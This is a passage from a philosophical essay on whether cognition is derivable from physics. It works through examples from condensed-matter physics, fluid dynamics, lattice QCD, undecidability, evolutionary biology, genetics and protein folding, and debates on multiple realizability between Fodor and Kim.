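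Akagi (2021), in *Cognition as the sensitive management of an agent's behavior*, offers a formula with three adjustable terms that may be a way round this. A process is cognitive if it is part of a mechanism that belongs to an agent, is sensitive to the agent's circumstances and manages the agent's behaviour. Researchers can agree on the formula and still interpret "belongs to an agent", "sensitive" and "behaviour" more or less strictly. On a strict reading, behaviour means visible body movements at roughly animal speed, which excludes bacteria. A looser reading includes a microbe's movement towards or away from something, so bacteria can qualify. Every reading Akagi considers includes recognising a face and excludes a rock warming in the sun.

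He gives three sample readings of each of the three terms, which makes 27 combinations. Someone who could derive cognition from physics under every combination would not need to know which one was correct. The hardest would probably be those that define being sensitive to one's circumstances as having representations with content of their own, because philosophers disagree about what physical facts, if any, give a state such content.

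## Regularities in physics that are not derived from microphysics

Physicists often know exactly what they want to explain and still can't derive it from the laws that electrons and atoms obey, but they seldom conclude that something else is involved. If they are right, people who believe that cognition depends on physics need not worry much that nobody has derived it from physical laws. But cognitive scientists do not agree on what they want to explain.

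### Accepting the laws without being able to use them

*More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) is the best-known statement of this attitude. Anderson, who worked on the theory of solids, fully accepted reductionism, the view that everything, including "the workings of our minds and bodies", obeys the same fundamental laws. But he denied that someone who knew those laws could reconstruct the universe from them. He thought that each level of size and complexity needs new concepts, and that finding them takes as much inspiration as finding the laws did. He did not consider psychology to be applied biology, or biology to be applied chemistry.

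In *The Theory of Everything* (2000), Laughlin and Pines consider it absurd to try to predict the behaviour of a human brain from the equation that governs ordinary matter. The equation fits in a few lines and contains little more than Planck's constant and the charges and masses of electrons and nuclei. Physicists have confirmed it in minute detail for small atoms and molecules, and Laughlin and Pines call it the theory of everything for everyday purposes. But they complain that it has revealed nothing about many important things.

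One of Laughlin and Pines's reasons is the size of the calculation. To describe 300 coins lying on a table, we need 300 entries, each heads or tails. A quantum description of 300 particles with two states each needs a separate number for every combination of states. Two particles have four combinations and three have eight, so 300 have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Laughlin and Pines say that nobody can solve the equation accurately for more than about ten particles, and that no computer ever will. Their claim about computers may be too strong, because a quantum computer of the kind Deutsch proposed could hold the state of 300 such particles in 300 two-state parts. Its user could read out only a little of that information, however.

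Physicists have also used approximations to learn why atoms have the size they do and why some materials are transparent. Laughlin and Pines answer that such approximations need experiments to guide them, so they are least reliable where nobody has done the experiments.

Laughlin and Pines also appeal to exact results. The magnetic flux through a superconducting ring, whatever its material, comes in whole multiples of *h*/2*e*, where *h* is Planck's constant and *e* is the charge of an electron. They argue that approximate calculations cannot predict exact results, so this one must come from a "higher organizing principle" and not from the equation for electrons and nuclei.

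But people can derive an exact result without solving the whole equation. Drossel gives the derivation in a footnote to *Strong emergence in condensed matter physics* (2019), although she shares much of their view. The superconducting electrons behave as a single wave, which has to match up with itself after one trip round the ring, and only certain amounts of flux allow that. The derivation uses ordinary quantum mechanics, but it assumes that the electrons form such a wave. Deriving whether they will do so in a particular metal is much harder.

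### Superconductivity

In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found that mercury loses all its electrical resistance about four degrees above absolute zero. Anderson points out that physicists took 30 years to explain superconductivity after they had every fundamental law they needed. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published the explanation, now called BCS theory, in 1957.

They started from the fact that electrons in a metal can attract each other slightly, although their charges repel. An electron moving through the metal pulls the positively charged atoms towards it. The atoms are heavy and slow to move back, so they briefly leave a region of extra positive charge that attracts another electron. At low temperatures the electrons form pairs, and the pairs share a single quantum state. Breaking a pair takes a minimum amount of energy, which is more than most disturbances in a cold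 metal can supply, so the current flows without resistance.

The theory says that the temperature at which this begins, *T*, depends on the strength of the attraction, λ, roughly as

*T* ∝ e^(−1/λ).

Physicists usually deal with a weak force by first ignoring it and then adding corrections proportional to λ, λ² and so on. Here every such correction is zero, so someone using this method could calculate forever and never find superconductivity, even though it follows from the assumptions.

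Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer assumed the metal's regular lattice of atoms and a simplified version of the attraction between electrons, which Bardeen and others had already worked out, rather than starting from the equation for electrons and nuclei. McKenzie notes that they also knew from experiments what the theory had to explain. Each successful theory of superconductivity was more detailed than the one before it, and physicists later showed that the earlier ones follow from BCS theory.

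Physicists still find it hard to predict which materials will superconduct. McKenzie reports that transition temperatures calculated from a material's composition are often wrong by about 50 per cent. Such errors are likely because the formula is sensitive to small changes in λ. If λ is 0.25, a 10 per cent mistake in λ changes the predicted temperature by about 40 per cent.

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered superconductivity in the cuprates, compounds of copper and oxygen, some of which superconduct at temperatures above that of liquid nitrogen. Nobody had predicted this, and physicists still disagree about what makes the electrons pair. In a July 2026 version of his review, McKenzie says that BCS theory fails when electrons interact as strongly as they do in cuprates, though a modified form of it describes the superconducting state surprisingly well. Laughlin and Pines suspected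 that cuprate superconductivity could not be derived from the microscopic equation, even in principle. They offered little evidence for this beyond the failure of attempts so far, and someone in the 1930s could have made the same argument about superconductivity in mercury, which was then unexplained.

### Fluids from colliding particles

The standard equation for the flow of a fluid such as water is

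∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)**u** = −∇*p* + ν∇²**u**.

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid whose velocity is **u**. The right side gives its two causes, differences in pressure *p* (divided by the density) and friction between neighbouring layers, which depends on the viscosity ν. Claude-Louis Navier and George Stokes developed this equation in the first half of the nineteenth century, before physicists agreed that atoms existed. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert asked for a rigorous derivation of the laws of continuous matter from the behaviour of atoms.

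In 2025, Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma derived the equations of fluids from Newton's laws for a gas of tiny hard balls that bounce off each other. They first derived Boltzmann's equation, which describes how the proportions of balls with different velocities change over time, and then derived the fluid equations from it. Oscar Lanford had completed the first step in 1975, but only for a fraction of the average time between collisions. Boltzmann's equation assumes that two balls about to collide are statistically independent, but balls that have already collided may meet again, either directly or through collisions with other balls. Deng, Hani and Ma had to show that these repeat encounters remain too rare to matter over much longer times.

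Their proof applies when the number of balls, *N*, is very large and each ball's diameter, *d*, is very small. How often a ball collides depends on *Nd*², and the share of space the balls fill depends on *Nd*³. As *d* shrinks, *N* can grow fast enough to keep collisions frequent while the balls fill almost none of the space. The result therefore applies to a very thin gas. Nobody has a comparable proof for water, whose molecules are always touching, and nobody has one that starts from quantum mechanics.

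They also assumed that the balls start out in a random arrangement. This matters because the collisions would obey the same laws if they ran backwards, but friction in a fluid only slows things down. If we could reverse every ball's velocity at some moment, the gas would retrace its path and violate the fluid equation. Arrangements that lead to this are possible but extremely improbable. Drossel had already objected that derivations of this kind hide the randomness in the initial conditions instead of getting it from deterministic laws. She is right that the laws of motion alone are not enough. But deriving what a particular gas will do also requires knowing how it started, and the dependence claim has always included such facts.

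### The mass of the proton

A proton consists of quarks held together by particles called gluons. Gluons have no mass, and the masses of the quarks make up only about one per cent of the proton's. Luu and Meißner (2019), in *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective*, explain that nearly all the rest comes from the interactions of the gluons, which act on each other as well as on the quarks. The basic equation for quarks and gluons fits on one line, but nobody can work out the proton's mass from it with pencil and paper.

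In 2008 Stephan Dürr and colleagues used supercomputers to calculate the proton's mass from quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and gluons. They replaced continuous space and time with a grid of points and generated many random samples of the gluon field on it. The signal from a particle of mass *M* fades as e^(−*Mt*) along the grid's time direction, so they found the mass from how fast the signal faded. They repeated the calculation with finer grids and larger boxes, and estimated the result for continuous space and time. They got 936 million electron volts, with an uncertainty of a few per cent, compared with a measured value of 938.

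This is about as close to a derivation from microphysics as physicists have come for a property of ordinary matter. But the theory doesn't determine how heavy quarks are, so Dürr's group had to work that out, along with the overall scale of the masses, from the measured masses of three other particles. They also treated two kinds of quark as equally heavy and ignored electric forces, which make little difference here.

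The group also had to specify which signal the computers should look for. A proton is the lightest particle with a certain combination of quarks and a certain spin. Quarks and spin are already part of the theory, so the group could specify the signal exactly without a bridge principle. They could not have used a similar list of properties to specify remembering.

### Questions that no general method can answer

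Physicists have also proved that some properties can't be derived by any general method. One is whether the spectral gap of a grid of quantum particles stays above some fixed amount or shrinks towards zero as the grid grows. The spectral gap is the difference in energy between a material's lowest state and the next one up, and it affects how the material behaves near absolute zero.

In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no computer program can determine, for every such grid, whether there is a gap. Their proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve this problem for all programs. If one could, somebody could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite. The prediction would be wrong, so the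 first program can't exist. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf designed grids whose lowest-energy state contains a record of a program running, so that whether there is a gap depends on whether the program ever stops. A method that could always determine whether there is a gap would therefore solve the halting problem.

This applies only to infinite grids. Physicists can in principle calculate the gap of any finite grid, because it has a finite number of energy levels. But as grids get larger, a gap may suddenly appear where smaller grids showed no sign of one, and there is no general way to calculate how large the grid has to be before that happens.

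Some people use results like this to argue for strong emergence. In 2009 Mile Gu and colleagues proved a similar result for infinite grids of simple magnets and presented it as a stronger version of Anderson's claim. More recent arguments go further, reasoning that if strongly emergent properties are those that nobody could deduce from the lower level even in principle, and no method can determine whether a grid has a gap, then the gap looks strongly emergent.

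However, the same argument applies to the Game of Life, Chalmers's own example of weak emergence. People can build a working computer out of its gliders, so no program can determine for every starting pattern whether all the cells will eventually die. Yet the rule determines everything that happens on the grid. This would not count as strong emergence under Wilson's test, which is whether the higher level has new powers.

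The argument does show that the derivation claim is ambiguous. The interactions between the particles determine whether there is a gap, so in one sense the answer follows from them. But for any consistent set of mathematical axioms that we could write down, there are grids for which those axioms do not prove the answer. If "deduce" means "prove in a finite number of steps", the dependence claim can be true of the gap while the derivation claim is false.

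Undecidability in infinite systems is unlikely to matter for cognition, because a brain has a finite number of particles and works for a limited time. For example, the halting problem is no obstacle to calculating whether a woman will dial a number within the next minute, or the odds that she will.

### Whether broken symmetry is strong emergence

The longest-running dispute in physics about strong emergence concerns solids. The laws governing atoms are the same at every position and in every direction, but a crystal's atoms sit in particular places, in rows along particular directions. Physicists say that the crystal breaks the symmetry of the laws.

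Anderson introduces the idea with ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule of three hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom. The laws of physics are the same whichever way up the pyramid is, and the nitrogen passes back and forth through the hydrogens about 30 billion times a second, so on average it is no more on one side than the other. Phosphine has the same shape but is twice as heavy, and turns inside out far more slowly. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms and never turns into its mirror image, so chemists can ignore the symmetry when they describe it.

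Ellis (2020), in *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology*, makes this into an argument for strong emergence. Let *m* be the microscopic theory, *C* a way of coarse-graining it, and *M* the resulting theory of the solid, so that *M* = *C*(*m*). Let *S* be a symmetry, such as moving everything slightly to one side. The microscopic theory stays the same under *S*. If it makes no difference whether we coarse-grain first or move everything first, then

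*S*(*M*) = *S*(*C*(*m*)) = *C*(*S*(*m*)) = *C*(*m*) = *M*.

The theory of the solid should therefore have the symmetry too, but the solid doesn't. Ellis concludes that physicists get the right answer only by adding to the microscopic theory something they learned from the solid, such as its lattice.

Drossel thinks that physicists routinely rely on regularities they have not derived from microphysics. She quotes Anthony Leggett, who called the supposed derivations of solid-state physics from microscopic principles "almost all bogus". One of his examples is Ohm's law, according to which the current through a wire is proportional to the voltage. People can derive it only by adding assumptions they would hardly have thought of without knowing the answer. Some "proved" that it holds for all materials, and then found that it fails for superconductors.

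Luu and Meißner take the opposite side. They work with effective field theories, like the one in Carroll's argument, and stress that the lower level determines which terms such a theory can contain. In the 1930s Enrico Fermi described the decay of a neutron as four particles meeting at a point. His theory worked very well until experiments reached energies high enough to detect the heavy particle that carries the force, and physicists now understand why it worked. Luu and Meißner infer that whatever an effective theory predicts is deducible in principle from the theory below it. Ellis replies that physicists studying solids often build their effective theories directly from experiments, and the success of those theories doesn't show that anyone could derive them from a lower level.

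His argument about symmetry has a simpler answer. A pencil balanced on its tip will fall in one particular direction, even though the laws favour no direction. Similarly, symmetric laws allow a crystal to form in any position. We can use them to work out how far apart its atoms will be, but to learn where this crystal is, we also need to know how it began. That is a further physical fact about atoms, and it does not have to come from a higher level.

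Landsman (2018) gives a more exact version of this answer in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Quantum Systems*. Strictly speaking, quantum theory allows only an infinite system to break a symmetry in its lowest-energy state. But he argues that a system's sensitivity to tiny asymmetric disturbances grows exponentially with its size. A disturbance that would hardly affect a small molecule will therefore push a large enough finite system into one of the asymmetric states.

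Ellis considers the objection that the positions and speeds of all the particles determine everything about the solid. He appeals again to quantum randomness, and adds that a record of every particle would show what happened but not why. This second reply is about explanation, and someone could accept it along with the dependence claim.

Drossel also has an objection that does not depend on symmetry. Quantum mechanics says that large objects, like small ones, can be in a combination of two places at once, but we always find a table in one place. Leggett concluded that quantum mechanics must break down somewhere between the atom and human consciousness. If he is right, the known laws are incomplete, but they would be incomplete for tables too, and the missing law might still be about particles.

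Each side accuses the other of making an untestable claim. Luu and Meißner know of no predictions from strong emergence and rank it no higher than astrology. Drossel calls full reduction a metaphysical belief because calculating how even 1,000 particles behave would take more information than the universe contains. Both exaggerate. Broad's claim about chemical compounds was testable and turned out to be wrong, and every successful calculation, like the one for the proton, is some evidence for reduction.

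### How a deduction can produce something new

Many participants in this dispute assume that a property is either emergent or reducible, but Butterfield thinks it can be both. He defines emergent behaviour as novel and robust, and admits that deducing novel behaviour sounds odd, because a valid deduction adds nothing to its premises. He answers that the behaviour is novel compared with that of smaller systems, and that one can deduce it by considering what happens as the number of parts grows without limit.

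Landsman repeats a mathematical example of Butterfield's. For each positive whole number *N*, consider a line that stays at −1 until *x* = −1/*N*, climbs steadily to 1 at *x* = 1/*N*, and stays there. None of these lines has a break, but as *N* grows they approach a limit that jumps from −1 to 1 at *x* = 0. The jump is new, yet we can deduce it from the lines.

Melting is similar. Physicists can derive a perfectly sudden change only for an infinite amount of ice, so some people say the theory of molecules can't explain how real ice melts. Three or four molecules don't show anything like a sudden change, but an ice cube has more than 10²², and when *N* is that large, the line above rises so steeply that no instrument could tell it from a jump. Butterfield holds that this very steep change, which happens before the limit, is the physically real one.

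So even if cognition is new and striking compared with what single neurons do, it could still be derivable.

### What physicists could already measure

Nobody can derive superconductivity in cuprates from the equation for electrons and nuclei, but few physicists doubt that it depends on them. They have good reasons. The same particles and laws explain superconductivity in mercury, and taking a little oxygen out of a cuprate changes the temperature at which its resistance disappears. People who think that cognition depends on physics can argue similarly. Brains contain the same particles as everything else, and damaging a brain or giving it drugs changes what a person can remember. The lack of a derivation is therefore weak evidence against the claim that cognition depends on physics.

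However, the physicists could say what they were trying to derive. Kamerlingh Onnes could measure resistance, Navier and Stokes had written down an equation, and Dürr's group knew what a proton weighs. Cubitt and his colleagues needed an exact definition of the gap even to prove that no method could always find it. *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025) treats emergence as measurable and uses a fridge magnet as an example. The magnet's magnetisation is a single number, which falls to zero when the magnet is heated to about 450°C. Some mental abilities can also be measured with a single number, such as how many digits someone can repeat back, but nobody has a number that falls to zero where cognition stops.

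The history of energy shows what can happen when people have a derivation but do not yet understand its result. If a particle of mass *m* moves at speed *v* under a force that comes from a potential *V*, Newton's laws imply that

½*mv*² + *V*

never changes. Coleman (2018), in *Emergence and Reductionism*, points out that Joseph-Louis Lagrange knew this in 1788, and that William Rowan Hamilton gave the quantity a symbol in 1835 without discussing why it mattered. Neither had our concept of energy. In everyday life, friction seems to destroy motion, so it was hard to see that anything was conserved until physicists understood that heat is the motion of a body's smallest parts.

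Lagrange's result was correct, and later physicists could recognise it as a case of the conservation of energy because they had learned to measure heat and compare it with work. Like Lagrange, neuroscientists might derive a fact about networks of neurons that is central to explaining cognition, but they would need to know more about cognition to recognise its importance.

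## Regularities in biology that are not derived from microphysics

Biologists explain many regularities without mentioning atoms, and some of these explanations would be no better with atomic detail. Physicists, by contrast, want to derive superconductivity in cuprates from the equation for electrons and nuclei. If cognition is like the biological cases, we may not need to derive it from physics.

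### Why males and females are about equally common

In many species there are about as many males as females, which is odd, because one male can father the young of many females. The philosopher Elliott Sober traces attempts to explain sex ratios back to John Arbuthnot, who thought design was a better explanation than chance for why slightly more boys than girls are born each year. Charles Darwin offered an explanation based on natural selection in 1871 and withdrew it three years later. Carl Düsing published a mathematical model in 1884, and Ronald Fisher gave the argument its best-known form in 1930.

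Suppose a population has 100 males and 300 females, and they produce 1,200 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so the average male has 12 and the average female has 4. A pair with four sons can therefore expect 48 grandchildren. A pair with one son and three daughters can expect 24, and a pair with four daughters only 16. If parents pass on a tendency to have sons, it will spread. Males then become more common, and the advantage of having sons shrinks and disappears when the two sexes are equal in number. If males had started out more common, daughters would have had the advantage.

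This version assumes that a son costs his parents as much as a daughter. *Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio* notes that Fisher's own argument is more general. Suppose parents raise *m* sons at a cost of *c* each and *f* daughters at a cost of *d* each, and these children together have *N* young. The sons father all *N* and the daughters mother all *N*, so a unit of cost brings *N*/*mc* grandchildren if parents spend it on sons and *N*/*fd* if they spend it on daughters. Neither choice is better when

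*mc* = *fd*.

At that point, parents as a whole put equal resources into sons and daughters. If raising a son takes twice the resources of raising a daughter, there will be one son for every two daughters.

The University of Maryland's *Sex Ratio Allocation* adds the assumption that mating is random. Mating is not random in some tiny wasps, because brothers compete to mate with their own sisters. William Hamilton explained in 1967 that these wasps have mostly daughters because a few sons are enough to mate with them all.

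The argument does not depend on how an embryo becomes male or female. In mammals a Y chromosome usually determines sex, but in many turtles the temperature of the nest does. A turtle can have more sons by burying her eggs somewhere cooler, and selection will favour this when males are scarce. Düsing did not need to know about either mechanism. Nettie Stevens did not link sex to the Y chromosome until 1905, and biologists first reported the effect of temperature, in a lizard, in 1966.

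The mechanism does matter when the regularity fails. In 2018 Michael Jensen and colleagues reported that more than 99 per cent of young green turtles from the warm beaches of the northern Great Barrier Reef were female. Fisher's argument implies that mothers who produce sons there now have a large advantage, but green turtles take decades to mature, and the beaches are warming faster than selection can respond. To predict what will happen to these turtles, biologists need to know how heat affects their eggs.

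A reductionist can explain why mammals have roughly equal numbers of sons and daughters by the way chromosomes separate, since half of a male's sperm carry a Y. That does not explain why selection has kept this arrangement, or why turtles, which have nothing like it, should also tend towards equal investment in the two sexes.

The argument does not support separate laws of life. Every mating and birth is still a physical event, and someone who could track all the particles could predict each one. But to learn that the outcome would have been the same with a different mechanism, they would have to group together very different physical processes as "having a son". Biologists can do this because they have a good characterisation of the two sexes, in which males are the ones with the smaller sex cells.

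### Whether molecules improve an explanation

Kitcher (1984) argues in *1953 and all That. A Tale of Two Sciences* that even the inheritance of genes, which seems much closer to chemistry, has an explanation that molecular detail would not improve.

Gregor Mendel found that pea plants pass on the shape and colour of their seeds independently. If a plant has two versions of one gene, *A* and *a*, and two of another, *B* and *b*, each of the combinations *AB*, *Ab*, *aB* and *ab* appears in a quarter of its sex cells. Chromosomes come in matching pairs, which line up before a cell divides to make sex cells. The partners then separate, and each sex cell gets one from each pair. Which partner it gets from one pair has no effect on which it gets from another, so genes on different pairs assort independently.

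*Sex and Death* (Sterelny and Griffiths, 1999) also describes the main exception. Thomas Hunt Morgan's laboratory located genes on chromosomes, which meant that genes on the same chromosome could not be independent of each other. They tend to be inherited together, although paired chromosomes sometimes swap segments and separate them.

Kitcher thinks the pairing and separation of chromosomes explains why genes assort independently, and that we don't need to know what chromosomes consist of. He puts cell division in a wider class of processes that bring things together in pairs and then send the members of each pair to different places. If you tossed a coin for each of several pairs of gloves to decide which glove went into which of two boxes, you would get the same proportions. The forces that pair and separate things could be electromagnetic, or even gravitational. He argues that because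 these processes have nothing in common at the level of molecules, a molecular account would leave out the feature that explains the result.

Larger things can also explain smaller ones. In one of Kitcher's examples, a mutation changes the shape of cells in an embryo's limb, leaving a gap between cells that normally touch. Certain molecules then cannot cross the gap to switch on other genes. The gap explains why those genes stay off, whatever molecules lie on either side of it. Kitcher accepts that the gap is itself an arrangement of molecules, and that every biological event is a physical one.

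The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg replied that Kitcher had only found a limit of the human mind. According to *Reduction and instrumentalism in genetics* (1992), Rosenberg thought this kind of antireductionism leads to instrumentalism, the view that biological theories are useful tools and not descriptions of how nature is organised. A being with a better mind could follow the molecules and would have no use for such theories. Kitcher had expected this reply, and thought that such a being would still miss something real, namely what cell division has in common with the gloves. But the being could notice the resemblance, because where the chromosomes are and when they move apart are physical facts too. Kitcher has shown that one needs to group those facts in the right way, but once somebody has supplied the grouping, the result might still be derivable from physics.

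Kenneth Waters replied in 1990 that molecular biology had improved the explanation, particularly of how chromosomes swap segments during certain cell divisions. Some fungi keep all the products of one such division together in a small sac, where biologists can count them. Usually half carry each version of a gene, but sometimes the split is six to two. Biologists can't see why through a microscope. In 1964 Robin Holliday proposed that during a swap a strand of DNA from one chromosome pairs with a strand from the partner chromosome, and that the cell then repairs any mismatch, turning one version of the gene into the other.

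Kitcher himself mentions an exception, a house-mouse gene. Half the sperm of a male with one copy should carry the gene, but 95 per cent do. Biologists have since found that the chromosome with this gene makes substances that impair sperm without it. So Kitcher is right that pairing and separation explain independent assortment when every chromosome is equally likely to be passed on, but explaining why the chances are equal or unequal often requires chemistry.

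Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, concludes that neither kind of explanation is better in itself. General explanations cover more cases and detailed ones go deeper, and he thinks the choice between them is a matter of taste. He imagines that cigarette smoke always contains one of two substances that cause cancer. If they do so with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the shares of smokers who inhale them are *w*₁ and *w*₂, a smoker's chance of cancer is

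*p* = *p*₁*w*₁ + *p*₂*w*₂.

If the chances are 20 and 10 per cent and the shares are equal, the average is 15 per cent. That figure is correct for smokers in general but wrong for each group of smokers, and it would change if manufacturers changed the tobacco. A doctor who knew which substance a patient had inhaled could explain more. In *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, Ross objects that Sober's set-up omits important features of such cases, and that the causal complexity common in biology does create problems for reductive explanation.

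### How chemistry changed the gene

Kim used the gene as his model of functional reduction, with DNA filling the role of passing on characteristics. Early geneticists, however, treated genes as hypothetical units, and *The birth of classical genetics as the junction of two disciplines* notes that their theory did not address what genes were made of. Vicedo, in *The Chromosome Theory of Mendelian Inheritance*, likewise describes genes as entities that scientists first introduced by their function and later identified with chromosomes.

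Geneticists had assumed that a single unit, the gene, affected a trait, mutated, and was exchanged whole between chromosomes. In the 1950s Seymour Benzer used a virus that infects bacteria to show that mutations can affect very small parts of a gene and that exchanges can happen inside one.

The idea of a mutant gene changed too. According to Kitcher, it first meant a piece of chromosome that produced an unusual trait which offspring could inherit. Then Calvin Bridges studied Bar, a fruit-fly mutation that narrows the eyes, and geneticists learned that such traits can also arise when whole stretches of chromosome move or repeat. They therefore restricted the term to changes inside a gene. Once they knew the structure of DNA, they could identify those changes as the loss, addition or replacement of chemical units along the strand.

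Kitcher argues that nobody can say in purely molecular terms which pieces of DNA are genes. Genes vary in length, and for any length there are pieces of DNA that are not genes. Some genes carry instructions for making a protein, while others are places where a protein attaches and switches off neighbouring genes. Listing the structure of every gene that has ever existed would not be enough, because a law about genes also has to cover those that might have arisen but didn't. Kitcher also wonders whether atoms that came together in space by chance, in exactly the arrangement of a fruit-fly gene, would be a gene. If not, being a gene depends partly on history.

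Biologists still derived an important fact about genes from chemistry. Hermann Muller and others had found it hard to see how a complicated molecule could copy itself, especially after X-rays had damaged it. James Watson and Francis Crick's model of DNA showed how any stretch of DNA can be copied, damaged or not. Because this applies to all DNA, biologists didn't have to decide which stretches were genes to derive it.

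Researchers could learn some things about cognition in the same way. If all living nerve cells need energy, then so do the ones people use to remember telephone numbers. But this method works only for properties that cognition shares with everything around it. A researcher who wants to know how remembering differs from digestion, or from guessing, has to say which processes count as remembering.

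### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and its function usually depends on that shape. In experiments around 1960, Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues used chemicals to unfold an enzyme and then removed the chemicals. The enzyme folded again and worked as before, which suggested that the order of its amino acids determines its shape in the right surroundings. This was good evidence that the shape depends on the order, although nobody could then work out the shape from the order.

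In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein could not find its folded shape by trying every possible shape. In a common version of his calculation, each of 100 amino acids can take three positions, which gives 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Trying them all at ten trillion a second would take about 10²⁷ years. McKenzie reports that real proteins take between 10⁻⁸ and 10³ seconds to fold.

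Proteins can fold so fast because they don't search at random. Segments of the chain can fold on their own, and ten amino acids with three positions each have only 59,049 possible shapes. Changes that bring the protein closer to its final shape also tend to lower its energy, so the whole chain tends to move toward that shape. Ken Dill showed that a model needs little chemistry to produce this kind of behaviour. His model is a chain on a grid, with two types of link in place of the twenty amino acids, only one of which avoids water. As the attraction between the water-avoiding links increases, the chain collapses quite suddenly into a few compact shapes with those links on the inside.

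Calculating the shape of a real protein from the forces between its atoms is much harder. A simulation has to advance in steps of about two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so a protein that folds in a thousandth of a second needs 500 billion steps, each with forces on thousands of atoms. The forces also have to be very accurate, because the energy that stabilises a folded protein is a small difference between much larger quantities. McKenzie gives this energy as about 40 kilojoules per mole, roughly that of two hydrogen bonds. In 2011 Kresten Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues simulated the folding of twelve small, fast-folding proteins on a specially built supercomputer, but they used simplified formulas for the forces, with some numbers fitted to experiments, rather than starting from the quantum mechanics of electrons and nuclei.

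AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, instead learned to predict shapes from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had already measured. It also compares a protein with its relatives in other species, because when two amino acids touch, a change in one often goes with a change in the other. In the July 2026 version of his review, McKenzie calls the problem of predicting the final shape arguably solved. He also cites an argument that physicists have largely explained, at least in outline, why folding is so fast and reliable.

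Some researchers think that AlphaFold has learned something like an approximate rule for a protein's energy. If so, it learned that rule from measured structures rather than deducing it from the laws of physics. Its success therefore shows that people can predict something extremely well without deriving it from those laws, but nobody takes this to mean that proteins obey laws of their own.

Researchers might predict cases of remembering the way AlphaFold predicts protein structures, by training a program on recordings of brain activity. AlphaFold's developers could use structures that other scientists had measured with X-rays, but the developers of this program would first need people to label which recordings show remembering. Where people agree on what counts, as they do about recalling a telephone number, the program might do very well. In disputed cases, it would only reproduce the labellers'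 judgement.

### One kind with many physical bases

Nests and chromosomes can both produce an even sex ratio. More generally, one higher-level kind can have many physical bases, and philosophers have used this point to argue that psychology can't be reduced to physics. Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) takes an example from economics. According to Gresham's law, if two coins have the same face value but one contains more silver, people spend the one with less. Every payment is a physical event, but some involve strings of shells, some banknotes, and others a signature on a cheque. Fodor thought it would be an accident "on a cosmic scale" if all possible payments matched a single kind in physics.

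Fodor argues that replacing "payment" with a long list of physical events joined by "or" would not give us a law. For example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat, but it is not a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat.

He expected the same of psychology. Different brains might do the same thing in different ways, and a computer might do it without neurons. Psychology would then exist because of how the world is organised, not because, as he put it, "neurons are so sadly small". His view also explains why psychological laws have exceptions. A law may hold for most of the physical mechanisms behind a mental state but fail for a few, and physiologists can explain the failures, as they can for the turtles.

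If Fodor is right, every case of remembering could be physical, and scientists could explain how each one happens, even though no law of physics corresponds to the laws of remembering. The dependence claim would then be true, but a Nagelian reduction of psychology would fail.

*Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim, 1992) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise. Kim argues that if we examined millions of pieces of green jade and then discovered that all of them were jadeite, we would have no evidence about nephrite, the other mineral called jade. "Jade is green" is really two laws, and a scientist must test each separately. Kim thinks pain may be similar. If experiments show that people become anxious when they feel sharp pains at random times, this is because of how human brains work, and we should not expect the same of Martians whose brains work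 differently.

Kim objects to grouping things that behave alike for unrelated reasons, or only happen to behave alike. He doesn't object to every category described with an "or". We could describe emeralds as "African or non-African" and still learn about one group from the other, because they are the same mineral. Scientists group things by what they can cause, and if a pain has only the causal powers of its physical basis, pains with very different bases belong to different scientific kinds.

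Psychology would then divide into separate sciences for people, reptiles and anything else with a mind, and scientists could reduce each one locally. Kim allows that even a species may be too broad, because brains differ between people and change with age and injury. He thinks human psychology is possible because people's brains happen to be similar enough. If Kim is right, no single derivation could show that cognition follows from physics. A derivation of human memory, for example, might not apply to memory in an octopus.

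Fodor replied in 1997 that it is not up to philosophers to decide whether there are laws about pain in general. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, finds that Fodor wavered between a claim about what we can know and a claim about the world itself. On the second reading, the force of higher-level laws does not come from physical laws, which would bring Fodor close to Broad. Loewer calls this view "immensely implausible".

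The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* notes that others doubt the premise Fodor and Kim share. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers compare a very broad psychological kind, such as hunger, with a very detailed description of the brain. Neuroscientists describe brains more broadly and use the same names for corresponding regions in people and monkeys.

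### Whether remembering is like jade

The sex-ratio argument shows how Fodor could be right about some kinds without those kinds having laws independent of physics. We can learn something about turtles from evidence about mammals because we know why the mechanism that determines sex makes no difference. In both groups, every offspring has one father and one mother. We have no comparable reason to expect jadeite and nephrite to be the same colour.

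Some facts about memory may have an explanation of this type. In 1991 the psychologists John Anderson and Robert Schooler studied the words in *New York Times* headlines. The longer a word had been absent, the less likely it was to appear on a given day, and this likelihood fell along much the same kind of curve as people's recall of what they have learned. Anderson and Schooler suggested that forgetting is suited to how often people will need a piece of information. If so, any memory adapted to the same surroundings should show a similar curve, whatever it is made of.

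Other facts could have either kind of explanation. People remember more for longer if they spread their study over several days, and fruit flies and sea slugs also form longer-lasting memories when their training is spaced out. This might be because information that keeps turning up at long intervals is worth keeping, which would be true for any creature. Or it might be because the nerve cells of all three use related proteins, in which case Kim would say that we have learned about those proteins and shouldn't expect the same effect in a computer.

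Researchers could look for the pattern in things that store information in quite different ways, but they would first have to decide which of those things remember. If they counted a thing as remembering only when it showed the pattern, the pattern would hold for everything that remembers by definition.

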